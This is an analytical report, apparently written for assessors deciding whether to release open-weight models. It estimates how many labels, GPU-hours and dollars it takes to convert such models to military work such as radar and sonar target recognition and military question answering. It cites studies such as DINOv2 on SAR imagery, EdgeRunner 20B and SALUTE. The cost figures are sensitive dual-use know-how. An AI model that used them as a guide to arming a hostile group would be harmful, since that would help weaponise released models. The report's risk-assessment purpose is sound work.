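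The threshold of 1,600 radar images is the point at which source examples stop improving the bound, not the number of images a conversion needs. The error at that point could still be far too high for the user. The threshold also scales with the VC dimension, V, so for a neural network with a V in the tens of millions, the same formula gives tens of millions of images. The theorem also describes pooling two sets of examples, but someone who downloads a model usually starts from its weights, without its training data.

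*Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014) gets closer to that situation by analysing a learner that reuses a finished source model and corrects it with m labelled target examples. Its bound divides the divergence by √m if the other settings stay fixed. Increasing the number of labelled examples from 100 to 10,000 therefore cuts the divergence's contribution to a tenth, even if photographs and radar images are as far apart as the measure allows. Because the bound contains unspecified constants, it shows how this contribution shrinks but not how many examples are enough.

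### Reusing what the model has already learned

None of these theorems describes the main reason fine-tuning is cheap. A network trained on photographs has learned to turn millions of pixel values into a representation, which is a much shorter list of useful features such as edges, textures and shapes. A new task may require learning only a new way to combine these features, which takes far fewer examples than learning the features as well.

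Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, put this into mathematics. Their learner works in two stages. It first learns a representation from t training tasks with n examples each, then keeps that representation fixed and learns a new task from m fresh examples. The error above the best achievable on the new task grows in line with

(1/ν) × √((C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)) + √(C(F)/m)

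C(H) is the complexity of the representation, C(F) is the complexity of the part specific to one task, and ν measures how diverse the training tasks were. If the original developer had plenty of data, the term before the plus sign is close to zero. The number of new examples needed then depends only on C(F), while for a learner starting from scratch it would depend on C(H) as well.

For a simple classifier, ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap to the best achievable error is √(r/m) for a learner who reuses the representation and √(p/m) for one who starts from raw inputs, where r is the number of features in the representation, p the number of raw inputs and m the number of labelled examples. With images of 100 by 100 pixels (p = 10,000) and a representation with 50 features, coming within 0.1 of the best achievable error takes 50/0.1² = 5,000 labelled images for the first learner and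 a million for the second. This 200-fold saving, which equals p divided by r, gives a rough idea of what an open-weight release could be worth to a user whose main expense is labels.

Diversity among the training tasks is the condition most likely to fail in a military conversion. If the new task depends on a feature that none of the training tasks required, nothing in training would have led the model to learn it, and Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that transfer is then impossible. The pattern of bright points that identifies a tank on radar, and how it shifts with the viewing angle, may be such a feature for a model trained only on photographs. But this result applies to models whose representation stays fixed, and fine-tuning can change the representation.

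The theorem also assumes that all the tasks use the same kind of input and differ only in what the model must predict from it. That is roughly true when an army retrains a photograph classifier to sort trucks by type, or when a developer adapts a general chatbot to military text in the same language. It is plainly false when a model trained on photographs is adapted to radar. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave both relaxing this assumption and analyzing fine-tuning to future work, so the theory that best explains cheap conversion does not yet cover the method usually used for it.

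### Pricing target examples against source examples

Hanneke and Kpotufe ask directly what a target label is worth to someone who already has source data. They replace divergence with a quantity called the transfer exponent, ρ (rho). It links the two domains through excess error, which is how much worse a classifier does than the best one in its class:

(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × excess source error, for every classifier in the class

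If C is 1, a classifier within 1% of the best on the source domain is within 1% of the best on the target domain when ρ is 1, 10% when ρ is 2, and about 22% when ρ is 3. Unlike a symmetric divergence, the exponent can differ by direction. For example, moving from photographs to radar might be harder than the reverse.

The best excess error that any method can guarantee, when the labels are clean and one classifier is best in both domains, is then roughly the smaller of

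(V/source examples)^(1/ρ) and V/target examples

Suppose V is 1,000 and the user wants to be within 5% of the best classifier. Without source data, that takes 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 labelled target examples. If the labels are very noisy, the 0.05 has to be squared, and the number rises to 400,000. If the user has a million clean source examples and ρ is 2, they are worth about 32,000 target examples, so the user needs no target labels. If ρ is 3, they are worth 10,000, half of what is required. These figures ignore constants, so they are useful for comparing cases but not for estimating how many examples a real project needs.

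This analysis implies that a learner who knew which of the two datasets was better could discard the other and do as well, up to a constant factor. But in fine-tuning, a pretrained model combined with a small labelled set often does much better than either would alone. The analysis probably misses this because it does not include a shared representation. *Help Me Help You* (2024), a later study of the combined value of source and target data, states that its results do not capture the savings from shared representations. One body of theory therefore estimates the value of target examples and another explains why fine-tuning needs so few of them, but an assessor would need a single theory that did both.

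### Why worst-case lower bounds do not fill the gap

An upper bound on error can't show that a conversion is hard, so an assessor might turn to lower bounds, which are levels that error can't fall below. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a lower bound that matches the rate above. It is a minimax bound, meaning that it describes how well the best method does on the worst problem in a class. For any learning method, there is some pair of domains, with the given exponent and noise level, on which the method's excess error exceeds a constant times that rate with probability at least (3 − 2√2)/8, or about 2%.

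The theorem shows that every method does badly on some problem. It doesn't show that converting a particular model is hard, which would require every method to do badly on that one problem. The proof builds its hard cases from a handful of possible inputs, with labels arranged so that the data barely distinguish one case from another. Radar images of vehicles have far more structure. Two images of the same tank from slightly different angles resemble each other, and a learner can exploit the resemblance.

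The theorem also assumes that the learner has only two sets of labelled examples and a class of classifiers. A real user has more. The released model's pretraining data may have included radar images, and the user may have a simulator, or a stronger model that can supply labels. Each of these could reduce the cost without violating the lower bound.

The data can set a minimum error for a particular task. If two vehicle types produce the same echoes at a given resolution, no model can tell them apart from those images, whatever the user spends on fine-tuning. An engineer who knows the sensor can establish this, and it is a much better reason than a large divergence to call a conversion infeasible.

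For everything else, Hanneke and Kpotufe designed a procedure that doesn't require knowing the transfer exponent in advance, since no one knows it for a real pair of domains. The learner spends a little on source examples and the same on target examples, checks whether the data already guarantee the required accuracy, and doubles the spending if they don't. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the total cost is close to the lowest their worst-case theory allows. The procedure is theoretical, but an assessor can borrow the idea by labelling a few hundred target examples, fine-tuning the model on them, and repeating this with larger batches to see how fast the error falls.

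## Estimating the number of labelled examples from learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error (or accuracy) against the number of labelled examples used to train it. An assessor can fine-tune the model on a few increasingly large batches, test it after each one, fit a formula to the results, and extend the curve to estimate how many examples it would take to reach the accuracy a military user needs. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, notes that people in machine translation and medicine already use such curves to judge how much data to collect. The assessor doesn't need to know λ or the VC dimension, because the measurements come from the model that someone might convert. However, extending the curve beyond the measured points can give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three or by a factor of millions.

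### Turning a curve into a number of labels

The usual formula is a power law,

error = a × n^(−b)

where n is the number of examples, a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast the error falls. Two measured points are enough to work out both constants. If the error is e₁ with n₁ examples and e₂ with n₂, then

b = log(e₁/e₂) / log(n₂/n₁)

and the number of examples needed for a target error e is

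n = n₂ × (e₂/e)^(1/b)

Suppose the error falls from 20% with 100 examples to 10% with 400 (invented figures). Then b is 0.5, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. Reaching 5% would take 1,600 examples, and reaching 1% would take 40,000.

A power law usually describes only the middle of a curve. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) sketches an earlier region where the curve is nearly flat because the model has so few examples that it can only guess. At the other end, the error levels off at a floor that more data can't lower, for instance because some labels are wrong. When *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) fine-tuned models on labelled reviews, a power law with a floor fitted the results closely, although the fitted constants varied a good deal when the researchers resampled the data. Some curves don't follow this pattern. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves,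 includes cases where more data makes a model worse, and concludes that earlier work underestimated how common irregular curves are. An assessor should therefore measure more than the two points that the arithmetic requires.

Predicting a model's performance on a task from how well it did in pretraining would be cheaper than fine-tuning it, but such predictions are often unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published attempts to make them for language models and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental set-up could reverse or erase the trend.

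### Effective data transferred

A learning curve can also show how much data a user saves by starting from a released model. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared language models trained from scratch on Python code with models pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned on the same code. It defined the effective data transferred as the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to match the fine-tuned one. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text was equivalent to about 300 million extra characters of Python, roughly 1,000 times the fine-tuning data.

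When fine-tuning data were scarce, their results fitted

effective data transferred = k × D^α × N^β

where D is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. For the move from text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Ten times as much fine-tuning data therefore raises the effective data transferred by a factor of only 10^0.18, or about 1.5. The thousandfold multiplier drops to about 150, since the user now has ten times as much Python and the transfer has hardly grown. In proportion, then, pretraining helps most when the user has little data, which describes an armed group better than an army with archives. A tenfold larger model raises the effective data transferred by a factor of 2.4, so the saving should grow as developers release larger models.

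When data was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, an effect called negative transfer. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that pretraining had left the weights in a position that further training couldn't easily change. They did not establish whether large models behave the same way.

The thousandfold figure doesn't carry over to military tasks because it comes from one pair of domains and measures how well a model predicts the next token, not how accurately it labels examples. Lower prediction error doesn't always improve performance on a task. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which more pretraining data reduced this error without consistently improving translations. The same paper analyses pretraining followed by fine-tuning for ridge regression, a simple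 linear method, and identifies conditions under which the combination beats using either dataset alone. This is a step towards the joint theory that assessors lack, but ridge regression is much simpler than a neural network.

More recent measurements show that the saving depends on the task. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tuned vision models for prostate imaging and found that tasks closer to the pretraining generally needed less computing, relative to training from scratch. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and untrained networks on recordings of the heart's electrical activity, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At identifying a patient's sex, the best convolutional network trained from scratch scored 0.778 and a pretrained one scored 0.927. On a standard diagnosis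 dataset, a small network trained from scratch scored 0.962, and three pretrained ones scored between 0.879 and 0.948. The networks also differed in design, so pretraining may not explain all of these differences, but the results give an assessor good reason to measure the saving for each task.

### The Air Force Research Laboratory's radar experiment

The most useful published learning curve for a task of military interest comes from *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Inkawhich fine-tuned DINOv2, an open-weight model that Meta had trained on photographs from the web, to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The test used 29,284 images that the model hadn't trained on. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

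Inkawhich repeated the experiment with 10 to 500 labelled images of each vehicle type, averaging the results over ten random selections, and also with the whole training set of 68,091 images, about 1,700 per type. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that each model identified correctly.

| Model and method | 10 per type | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 14.8 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 61.5 | 82.7 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
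| DINOv2, unchanged, nearest match | 8.7 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 16.6 | 21.9 | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| DINOv2, unchanged, small trained classifier | 12.2 | 17.5 | 22.6 | 29.6 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| SARATR-X, fine-tuned | 13.2 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 52.1 | 75.4 | 88.2 | 98.1 |
| p1, fine-tuned | 22.1 | 34.2 | 45.5 | 60.5 | 79.6 | 90.1 | 98.6 |
| p3, fine-tuned | 51.7 | 65.4 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 91.6 | 96.1 | 99.4 |

A model trained on photographs thus reached nearly 99% accuracy on radar images, a case in which the divergence bound is uninformative. But it needed labelled radar images to do so. Its accuracy was 15% with 10 images per type, and it took 10,000 labels in total (250 for each of 40 types) to pass 80%.

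The two rows for unchanged DINOv2 give its accuracy without fine-tuning. The simpler method, nearest-match, gives a new image the label of the labelled image with the most similar features. With all 68,091 labels it was right 38.7% of the time, and fine-tuning did slightly better than that with 2,000. Training a small classifier on the unchanged features raised the figure to 63.7%. Both methods are quick, but an assessor who used nearest-match to test how well the model transfers would have overestimated the number of labels needed for 39% accuracy more than thirtyfold.

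The quick method still did poorly with a much larger model. The biggest version of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, has 78 times as many parameters as the DINOv2 in the table, but it scored 44% when Inkawhich tested it without fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't include a learning curve for the larger model after fine-tuning, which an assessor would want before the model's release.

### What radar pretraining adds

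The lower rows of the table cover models pretrained on radar images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) pretrained SARATR-X, a radar model from China's National University of Defense Technology, on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images. After fine-tuning, it did worse than the photograph model at every size of training set, so its specialised pretraining gave no advantage over a general vision model on this task.

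Inkawhich built p1 and p3 by training DINOv2 further on unlabelled radar images before fine-tuning it on labelled ones. For p1, the unlabelled set was about 110,000 images from public collections, none of them from the vehicle dataset used in the test. This model beat the original DINOv2 by 7 to 9 percentage points with 10 or 25 labels per type and by 6 with 50, but did slightly worse with 100 or more. Training on general radar images therefore replaced some labels only when labels were scarce.

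With 100 labels per type, p3 reached 82.7%. The original DINOv2 needed 250 per type to reach that level, so p3 saved 6,000 of 10,000 labels. But p3's unlabelled images included the entire training set of the vehicle task. The result is still valid because the test images were new to p3, but it applies only to someone who already has tens of thousands of images of the right vehicles, from the right sensor, and lacks only the labels.

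*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) reports that eight people spent six months collecting the vehicle images, and that 14 labellers and two inspectors then spent about four months labelling them. If they all worked full time, collecting took 48 person-months and labelling took 64. The full dataset has 194,324 labelled images, so each person-month of labelling yielded about 3,000. At that rate, saving 6,000 labels would save roughly two person-months.

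For a user starting without radar images, p3's route would probably cost more than it saved. It requires all 68,091 images, which have to be collected by flying a radar, while fine-tuning the original DINOv2 to the same accuracy requires only 10,000. A state with years of stored radar images has already paid for the flying, so the two person-months are a real saving. Labels may also cost such a state more than they cost Liu and colleagues, whose team had placed the vehicles itself and could identify them from its records. The state would have no such records for an opponent's vehicles.

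### How far an early estimate can miss

Suppose an assessor had stopped at 250 images per type. The errors at 100 and 250 images were 38.5% and 17.3%, so

b = log(38.5/17.3) / log(250/100) = 0.87

The power law predicts an error of 17.3 × (250/500)^0.87 = 9.4% at 500 images and 3.2% with the full dataset. The measured errors were 8.2% and 1.2%.

A small error in forecast accuracy can mean a large error in the number of labels, which is what the assessor wants to know. The fit that forecasts 97% accuracy where the true figure is 99% also implies that reaching 98.8% takes about 5,300 images per type, or 213,000 in all, when 68,091 were enough. At 3,000 labels per person-month, the estimate would be about 70 person-months of labelling instead of 22.

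Stopping earlier makes the estimate much worse. The next table shows how many images per type a power law predicts are needed for 95% accuracy when the assessor fits it to different pairs of neighbouring points on the DINOv2 curve.

| Points used (images per type) | Exponent b | Predicted images per type for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 25 | 0.14 | about 4 billion |
| 25 and 50 | 0.31 | about 158,000 |
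| 50 and 100 | 0.65 | about 2,300 |
| 100 and 250 | 0.87 | about 1,040 |
| 250 and 500 | 1.08 | about 790 |

The true number is between 500 and 1,700, and interpolating between the errors measured at those two points gives about 690. Every prediction in the table is too high. The exponent keeps rising because the first points come from the nearly flat part of the curve, where the model does little better than guess, and the curve steepens after that. Someone who labelled 25 images of each vehicle and extrapolated would conclude that the conversion is impossible. Adding a floor to the formula would make the predictions worse, because a floor can only raise the predicted error.

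Extrapolations can also underestimate the number of images needed. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested four formulas, including the power law, on standard image tasks. Their target for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 67% accuracy, which takes 900,000 images. Formulas fitted to results from up to 600,000 images misjudged the accuracy at 900,000 by 1 to 6% and the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000. Their power law tended to underestimate that number, whereas the one fitted to Inkawhich's points overestimates it. The difference probably arises because they fitted accuracy directly, using a formula with an extra constant, and because a model with 100 radar images per type is still close to the start of its curve.

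Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each. An assessor can do the same, and should trust a fit only after the next round of data confirms it. They also found that each formula for the curve is nearly always either too optimistic or too pessimistic, so using several gives a rough range for the number of examples needed.

### Why an estimate that is too high is the dangerous one

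Lucas and colleagues add a correction that raises the estimate because they were writing for engineers, who miss their target if they collect too little data. If the estimate is too high, an engineer labels some examples unnecessarily. An assessor who uses the same correction will overstate what a conversion costs a hostile user, which will make a release look safer than it is.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. If the estimate is too low, the developer may withhold a model that was safe to publish, and hospitals and small companies go without it until better data lets the developer reverse the decision. If the estimate is too high, the developer may release weights that it should have withheld and can't recall. When several formulas give different estimates, the assessor should report the whole range and plan around its lower end.

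The curve should also come from the best fine-tuning method that a competent user could manage, because a weak method understates performance at every point, as the nearest-match results showed. For a group without specialists, the assessor can separately add the cost of hiring or training them.

Inkawhich's curve is also biased in the opposite direction, because the test images came from the same scenes and viewing angles as the training images. Accuracy drops steeply in new scenes and at new angles, so a user in the field would need more data than the curve indicates. The assessor should not assume that this bias cancels the one in the extrapolation, since there is no reason for the two to be equal in size. The assessor should estimate the labels needed under the tested conditions as accurately as possible, then add the extra labels needed for new conditions as a separate item.

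### Military vehicles in photographs, and objects on the seabed

Fine-tuning can require far fewer labels when the new images resemble those the model learned from. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, fine-tuned a detector built on DINOv2 to find and name 15 types of military vehicle in ordinary photographs. They scored it by mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the vehicles and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 62.9 with 8 real photographs per type and 83.1 with 24.

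That is 360 labelled photographs in all. The radar task needed 10,000 labels to reach a numerically similar score of 82.7%. The two scores measure different things, and the radar task had more types to separate, so the ratio of the label counts doesn't measure how much harder radar is.

Adding synthetic images further reduced the need for real ones. With 8 real photographs per type, the best mixture of real and synthetic images scored 82.7, almost exactly what 24 real photographs achieved alone. An assessor who counts only real photographs could therefore overstate the number needed about threefold at the low end of the curve. Synthetic images helped less with 24 real photographs per type, where the best mixture scored 89.3. Synthetic images from 3D models scored only 26.6 on their own.

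These scores probably overstate how well the detector works. Fokkinga and colleagues note that most of their photographs are close-ups, with large, easily found vehicles, and that small or distant vehicles would be a harder test and more relevant to military users. They also tested only two training set sizes, which is enough to fit a power law, but the radar example is a reason not to extrapolate one far.

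Sonar images of the seabed look even less like photographs than radar images do, and pretraining on photographs helped there too. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, trained 14 networks to decide whether a sonar image contained an object of interest, testing each in a region of seabed that it hadn't trained on. Starting from ImageNet pretraining instead of random weights raised average precision for all 14, by between 0.1 and 59 points. The largest gain is weak evidence for the value of photographs, because that network scored 19.7 from a random start, about what guessing would give, so it had evidently failed to train. The F1 score, which balances missed objects against false alarms, fell from 68.5 to 64.5 for the smallest vision transformer, although the paper's text states that every network improved on both measures.

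Moore and colleagues also tried networks pretrained on radar or ultrasound images, which look more like sonar images than photographs do. Pretraining on photographs from ImageNet still gave higher average precision in every comparison. For one large network, ultrasound pretraining was slightly worse than no pretraining, a small case of negative transfer. They suggest that ImageNet worked better because it is much larger and more varied. Similarly, Inkawhich found that a version of DINOv3 trained on satellite photographs transferred to radar less well than one trained on web images, perhaps because a model learns about landscapes from satellite photographs and about objects from web images.

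An assessor who tested only the models whose training data looked closest to the military task could therefore miss the one that needs the fewest labelled examples, which may be a general photograph model with no obvious link to sonar or radar. Moore and colleagues didn't vary the size of their training set, so how many labels such a model would save on sonar remains unknown.

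## Costing the conversion of open language models to military text work

Military text is much cheaper to prepare than labelled radar images, which are expensive because someone has to know what each one shows. An army's manuals already contain the answers, and a language model can turn them into hundreds of thousands of questions and answers. Anyone can download many of the US armed forces' manuals, and several teams have trained open-weight models on them and published the results. Their papers show fairly well what the training costs, but less well how much it improves the model.

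### EdgeRunner 20B and its missing baseline

EdgeRunner AI, an American company, makes a system for running language models on laptops, phones and local servers, so that soldiers can use them without a network. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records that other language models had written from military documents and websites. The team did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs, then compared the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, with GPT-5, at the time OpenAI's leading closed model, on four sets of questions. Both models can reason for a shorter or longer time before answering, so each set has three results. A win means EdgeRunner 20B did reliably better than GPT-5.

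| Test set | Questions | Who prepared them | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | AI, checked by three Army officers | tie | tie | win |
| Combat medic | 446 | AI, checked by three Army officers | tie | tie | loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | a former Army cyber expert, without AI | tie | tie | tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI, checked by three Army officers | loss | win | win |

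Against GPT-5, EdgeRunner 20B had three wins, seven ties and two losses. The paper's summary describes this as matching or exceeding GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance" in all but two cases, which overstates what a tie means. A tie means only that the measured difference was not statistically reliable, and small tests often miss real differences. With medium reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions and 32% more on the medic questions, yet both results count as ties.

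The wins are also hard to interpret, because FitzGerald and colleagues publish only relative error rates. On the 5,000 general questions, EdgeRunner 20B made 5.4% fewer errors than GPT-5 with medium reasoning. That is a lead of about two percentage points if GPT-5 got 40% of the questions wrong, but about half a point if it got 10% wrong.

The paper's most serious omission, for an assessor, is that it doesn't report how gpt-oss-20b scored on any of the four military tests before fine-tuning. It gives the original model's scores only on general tests such as school mathematics. The comparison with GPT-5 can't show whether fine-tuning raised the military scores a great deal or hardly at all.

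General models can do well on military questions without conversion. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 of them on subjects such as rules of engagement and the handling of detainees, and their average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 88.7%, and GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3%. These scores can't serve as the missing baseline for EdgeRunner, which used different questions, but they show that a small model can come close to a leading one without military fine-tuning.

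One of the company's own runs used about a tenth as much training as the final model. With medium reasoning, it made only 1.6% more errors on the general military questions, a difference within the margin of error. Another run, with badly chosen settings, made 128% more errors than the final model on the same questions. Most of the training therefore improved accuracy very little, but knowing how to set it up mattered a lot.

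### SALUTE: a conversion with a known starting point

Park, In and colleagues (2026), who work at two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, report in *SALUTE* how their model scored before they trained it. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model that had been pretrained but not yet taught to chat, and trained it in three stages.

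- **Continued pretraining** had the model predict the next token in about 107 million tokens of public US military and government documents.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained it on 255,000 questions and answers, which another model had written from the documents and from ten years of official American and British defence news.
- **Preference training** gave it pairs of better and worse answers to the same question, about 19,000 of them on defence, and made it more likely to produce the better one.

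Each stage also included general examples to limit the loss of general skills. The team tested the finished model, Salute-LLM, on 973 four-option multiple-choice questions and 2,638 questions that required a written answer.

| Model | Multiple choice (% correct) | Written answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting point | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's ready-made chat version | 77.3 | 55.2 |
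| Qwen3-30B | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with document search | 80.9 | 60.4 |
| Salute-LLM | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 72.3 |

Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter base model's multiple-choice accuracy by 14 points, putting it ahead of a model almost four times its size. The gain is 8.7 points when measured against the chat version, which Alibaba also gives away. That comparison is more relevant because hardly anyone who wanted a tool for answering questions would use the base model as it is.

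Document search reduces the gain further. A program finds the three most relevant passages in a library of military documents and gives them to the ordinary chat model along with the question. This requires no training, and it closed more than a third of the gap between the chat model and Salute-LLM. Salute-LLM was still 5.1 points more accurate than the chat model with search, and it answered faster (0.4 seconds, against 3.9). Park and colleagues didn't report how Salute-LLM performs with the same search, so an assessor can't tell whether the gains from training and search would add up.

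### What each stage of training added

The researchers also trained versions of the model that skipped one or two stages, a method known as ablation.

| Training received | Multiple choice (% correct) | Written answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Continued pretraining only | 78.5 | 60.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 80.3 | 62.1 |
| Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | 85.1 | 63.5 |
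| Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | 84.6 | 63.5 |
| All three | 86.0 | 64.5 |

The gains from the different stages overlap a good deal. Continued pretraining by itself raised the score by 6.5 points, but leaving it out of the full sequence lowered the score by only 1.4 points, or 14 of the 973 questions. Leaving out preference training led to nine fewer correct answers. A score of 86% on a test of this length has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so neither drop is clearly distinguishable from chance. A user could probably skip either stage and end up with nearly the same model.

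Some of the improvement came from training on general examples. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers mixed their 255,000 defence examples with 939,000 general ones. When they repeated the stage with the defence examples alone, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of military knowledge was 81.6% instead of 85.1%. The general examples presumably helped by making the model better at following instructions and answering questions of any kind, which may also explain why Alibaba's chat version scores 5 points higher than its base model.

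### The computing bill

A standard rule of thumb estimates the computing that training requires:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations. Some models, such as gpt-oss-20b, use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use.

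SALUTE's first stage used 107 million tokens of military text and about 10 million of general text, about 117 million in total. The formula gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.17 × 10⁸) = 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A modern accelerator (a processor built for this kind of arithmetic) might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. At that rate, it would finish the stage in about 14,000 seconds, or just under four hours.

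According to the paper's appendix, the stage took about two hours on two Nvidia B200 accelerators, or about four GPU-hours. This is closer to the estimate than anyone should expect, since the speed a team gets from its hardware can easily differ by a factor of two or three from what an assessor assumes, but an error of that size hardly matters when the total is a few hours.

The later stages took much longer. The dollar figures below assume a rental price of $5 per GPU-hour.

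| Stage | Defence data | General data | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 107 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 4 | $20 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, first round | 255,000 examples | 939,000 examples | 80 | $400 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, second round | the same 255,000 | 100,000 examples | 22 | $110 |
| Preference training | 19,000 pairs | 273,000 pairs | 60 | $300 |
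| Total | | | 166 | $830 |

An assessor who applied the formula only to the military documents would count only 2% of the total computing. Even in the later stages, most of the computing went on general examples. The 255,000 defence questions and answers average about 175 tokens each, or 45 million in total. The first round of supervised fine-tuning went through them twice, which by the formula takes about three of the 80 GPU-hours. The general examples must account for most of the rest.

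These hours cover only the training of the final model. They exclude running the model that writes the questions, which can take more computing than the training itself. Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues (2025), in *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*, adapted a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral to French defence documents and estimated the energy used at each step. For the version with the most training data, writing the questions took about 59 kWh and the training 30 kWh. For the simplest version, writing the questions took 46 kWh and the training 7.5 kWh.

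The US Army's Research and Analysis Center trained TRACLM on more than 80 million tokens of Army publications. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, report that the third version took 26 hours to train on four A100 accelerators, or about 72 hours including the time spent generating its questions and answers.

Failed attempts add to the cost. If a team needed 40 runs, as EdgeRunner AI did, and each took as long as SALUTE's full sequence, it would use 6,640 GPU-hours, or about $33,000 at the same assumed price. That is probably too high, because most of EdgeRunner's runs were much shorter than its final one. The computing for a conversion like SALUTE's therefore costs from about $1,000 for a team that copies a working method to a few tens of thousands of dollars for one that has to find its own.

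### The people

None of these papers reports the hours worked, so an assessor has to guess them from what the papers describe. Ruiz and Sell say their centre ran its experiments "over the course of several months". If that means two people working full time for six months, at an assumed $10,000 per person-month, the labour cost $120,000. Ruiz and Sell also built three versions of the model and a set of tests during that time.

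Someone starting now would need far less time, because the published papers explain what worked, the training software is free, and the base models are better. A competent engineer might manage it in a month or two, although that is a guess. At the low end of that range, a SALUTE-like model would cost about $11,000, including $10,000 in wages, assuming the user can find such an engineer.

Checking the model takes another kind of skill. The three officers who vetted EdgeRunner's AI-assisted test sets had 5,626 questions to cover. At two minutes each, one person would need about 190 hours, more than a month of full-time work, just to produce a test. A careful army would have to pay for this again with each new subject.

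Running the converted model costs little. FitzGerald and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air, which is faster than most people read, and at 262 on a desktop graphics card. They estimate that doing the same work with GPT-5 over the internet would cost from $249 a year for a user who asks 25 questions per working day to $14,454 a year for a system that checks incoming information every minute. For many military users, the saving matters less than the ability to work on a classified or disconnected network, where GPT-5 isn't available.

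### How far to trust the scores

Companies with a commercial interest backed both of the recent models. Every author of the EdgeRunner paper works for EdgeRunner AI. Hanwha Systems employs three of SALUTE's authors and supplied 96% of the project's acknowledged funding. Both papers report some results that don't favour their own model, such as EdgeRunner's two losses, but each team chose its own tests and what to compare its model with.

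Outsiders can't repeat EdgeRunner's tests because the company keeps the questions secret, citing national security, though it offers to let members of the US military and civil servants audit them. Ruiz and Sell also keep their questions closed, because a model trained on them would get a meaningless score. Park and colleagues considered four existing defence benchmarks, found none open enough to use, and wrote their own. As a result, the papers on TRACLM, EdgeRunner 20B and Salute-LLM share no military test that a reader could use to compare the three models.

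AI models also marked the written answers. EdgeRunner's judge was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, and the paper describes no check of its marks against a person's. SALUTE's judge was gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model that EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned. To check its marks, the researchers had two people with defence experience mark three models' answers to 100 of the questions. They ranked the models in the same order as the AI judge, giving Salute-LLM 62.8 out of 100, Qwen3-30B 59.5 and Qwen3-8B 55.4. This is decent evidence that the ranking is right, and better evidence than the word-overlap scores that ChatBIT's developers relied on.

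A more worrying problem is that the tests resemble the training data. SALUTE's researchers made test questions from 1,200 passages they had kept out of all the training, but the same AI process wrote the questions for both training and testing. Unlike the other models, Salute-LLM had therefore practised on a quarter of a million questions of the same type. Some of its lead may come from familiarity with how these questions are worded and what sort of answer is wanted. Rousseau and colleagues give the same warning about their own results, in which two of their models beat much larger ones at summarising and writing titles.

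GPT-5 screened SALUTE's multiple-choice questions and rejected about seven of every eight. Five practitioners from a defence company then accepted all 400 questions they sampled, both written and multiple-choice. This suggests the questions are sound, but it doesn't show whether the other models would do as well with more practice. The screening may also have raised GPT-5's score of 92.2%, because it removed questions whose official answer GPT-5 marked as wrong.

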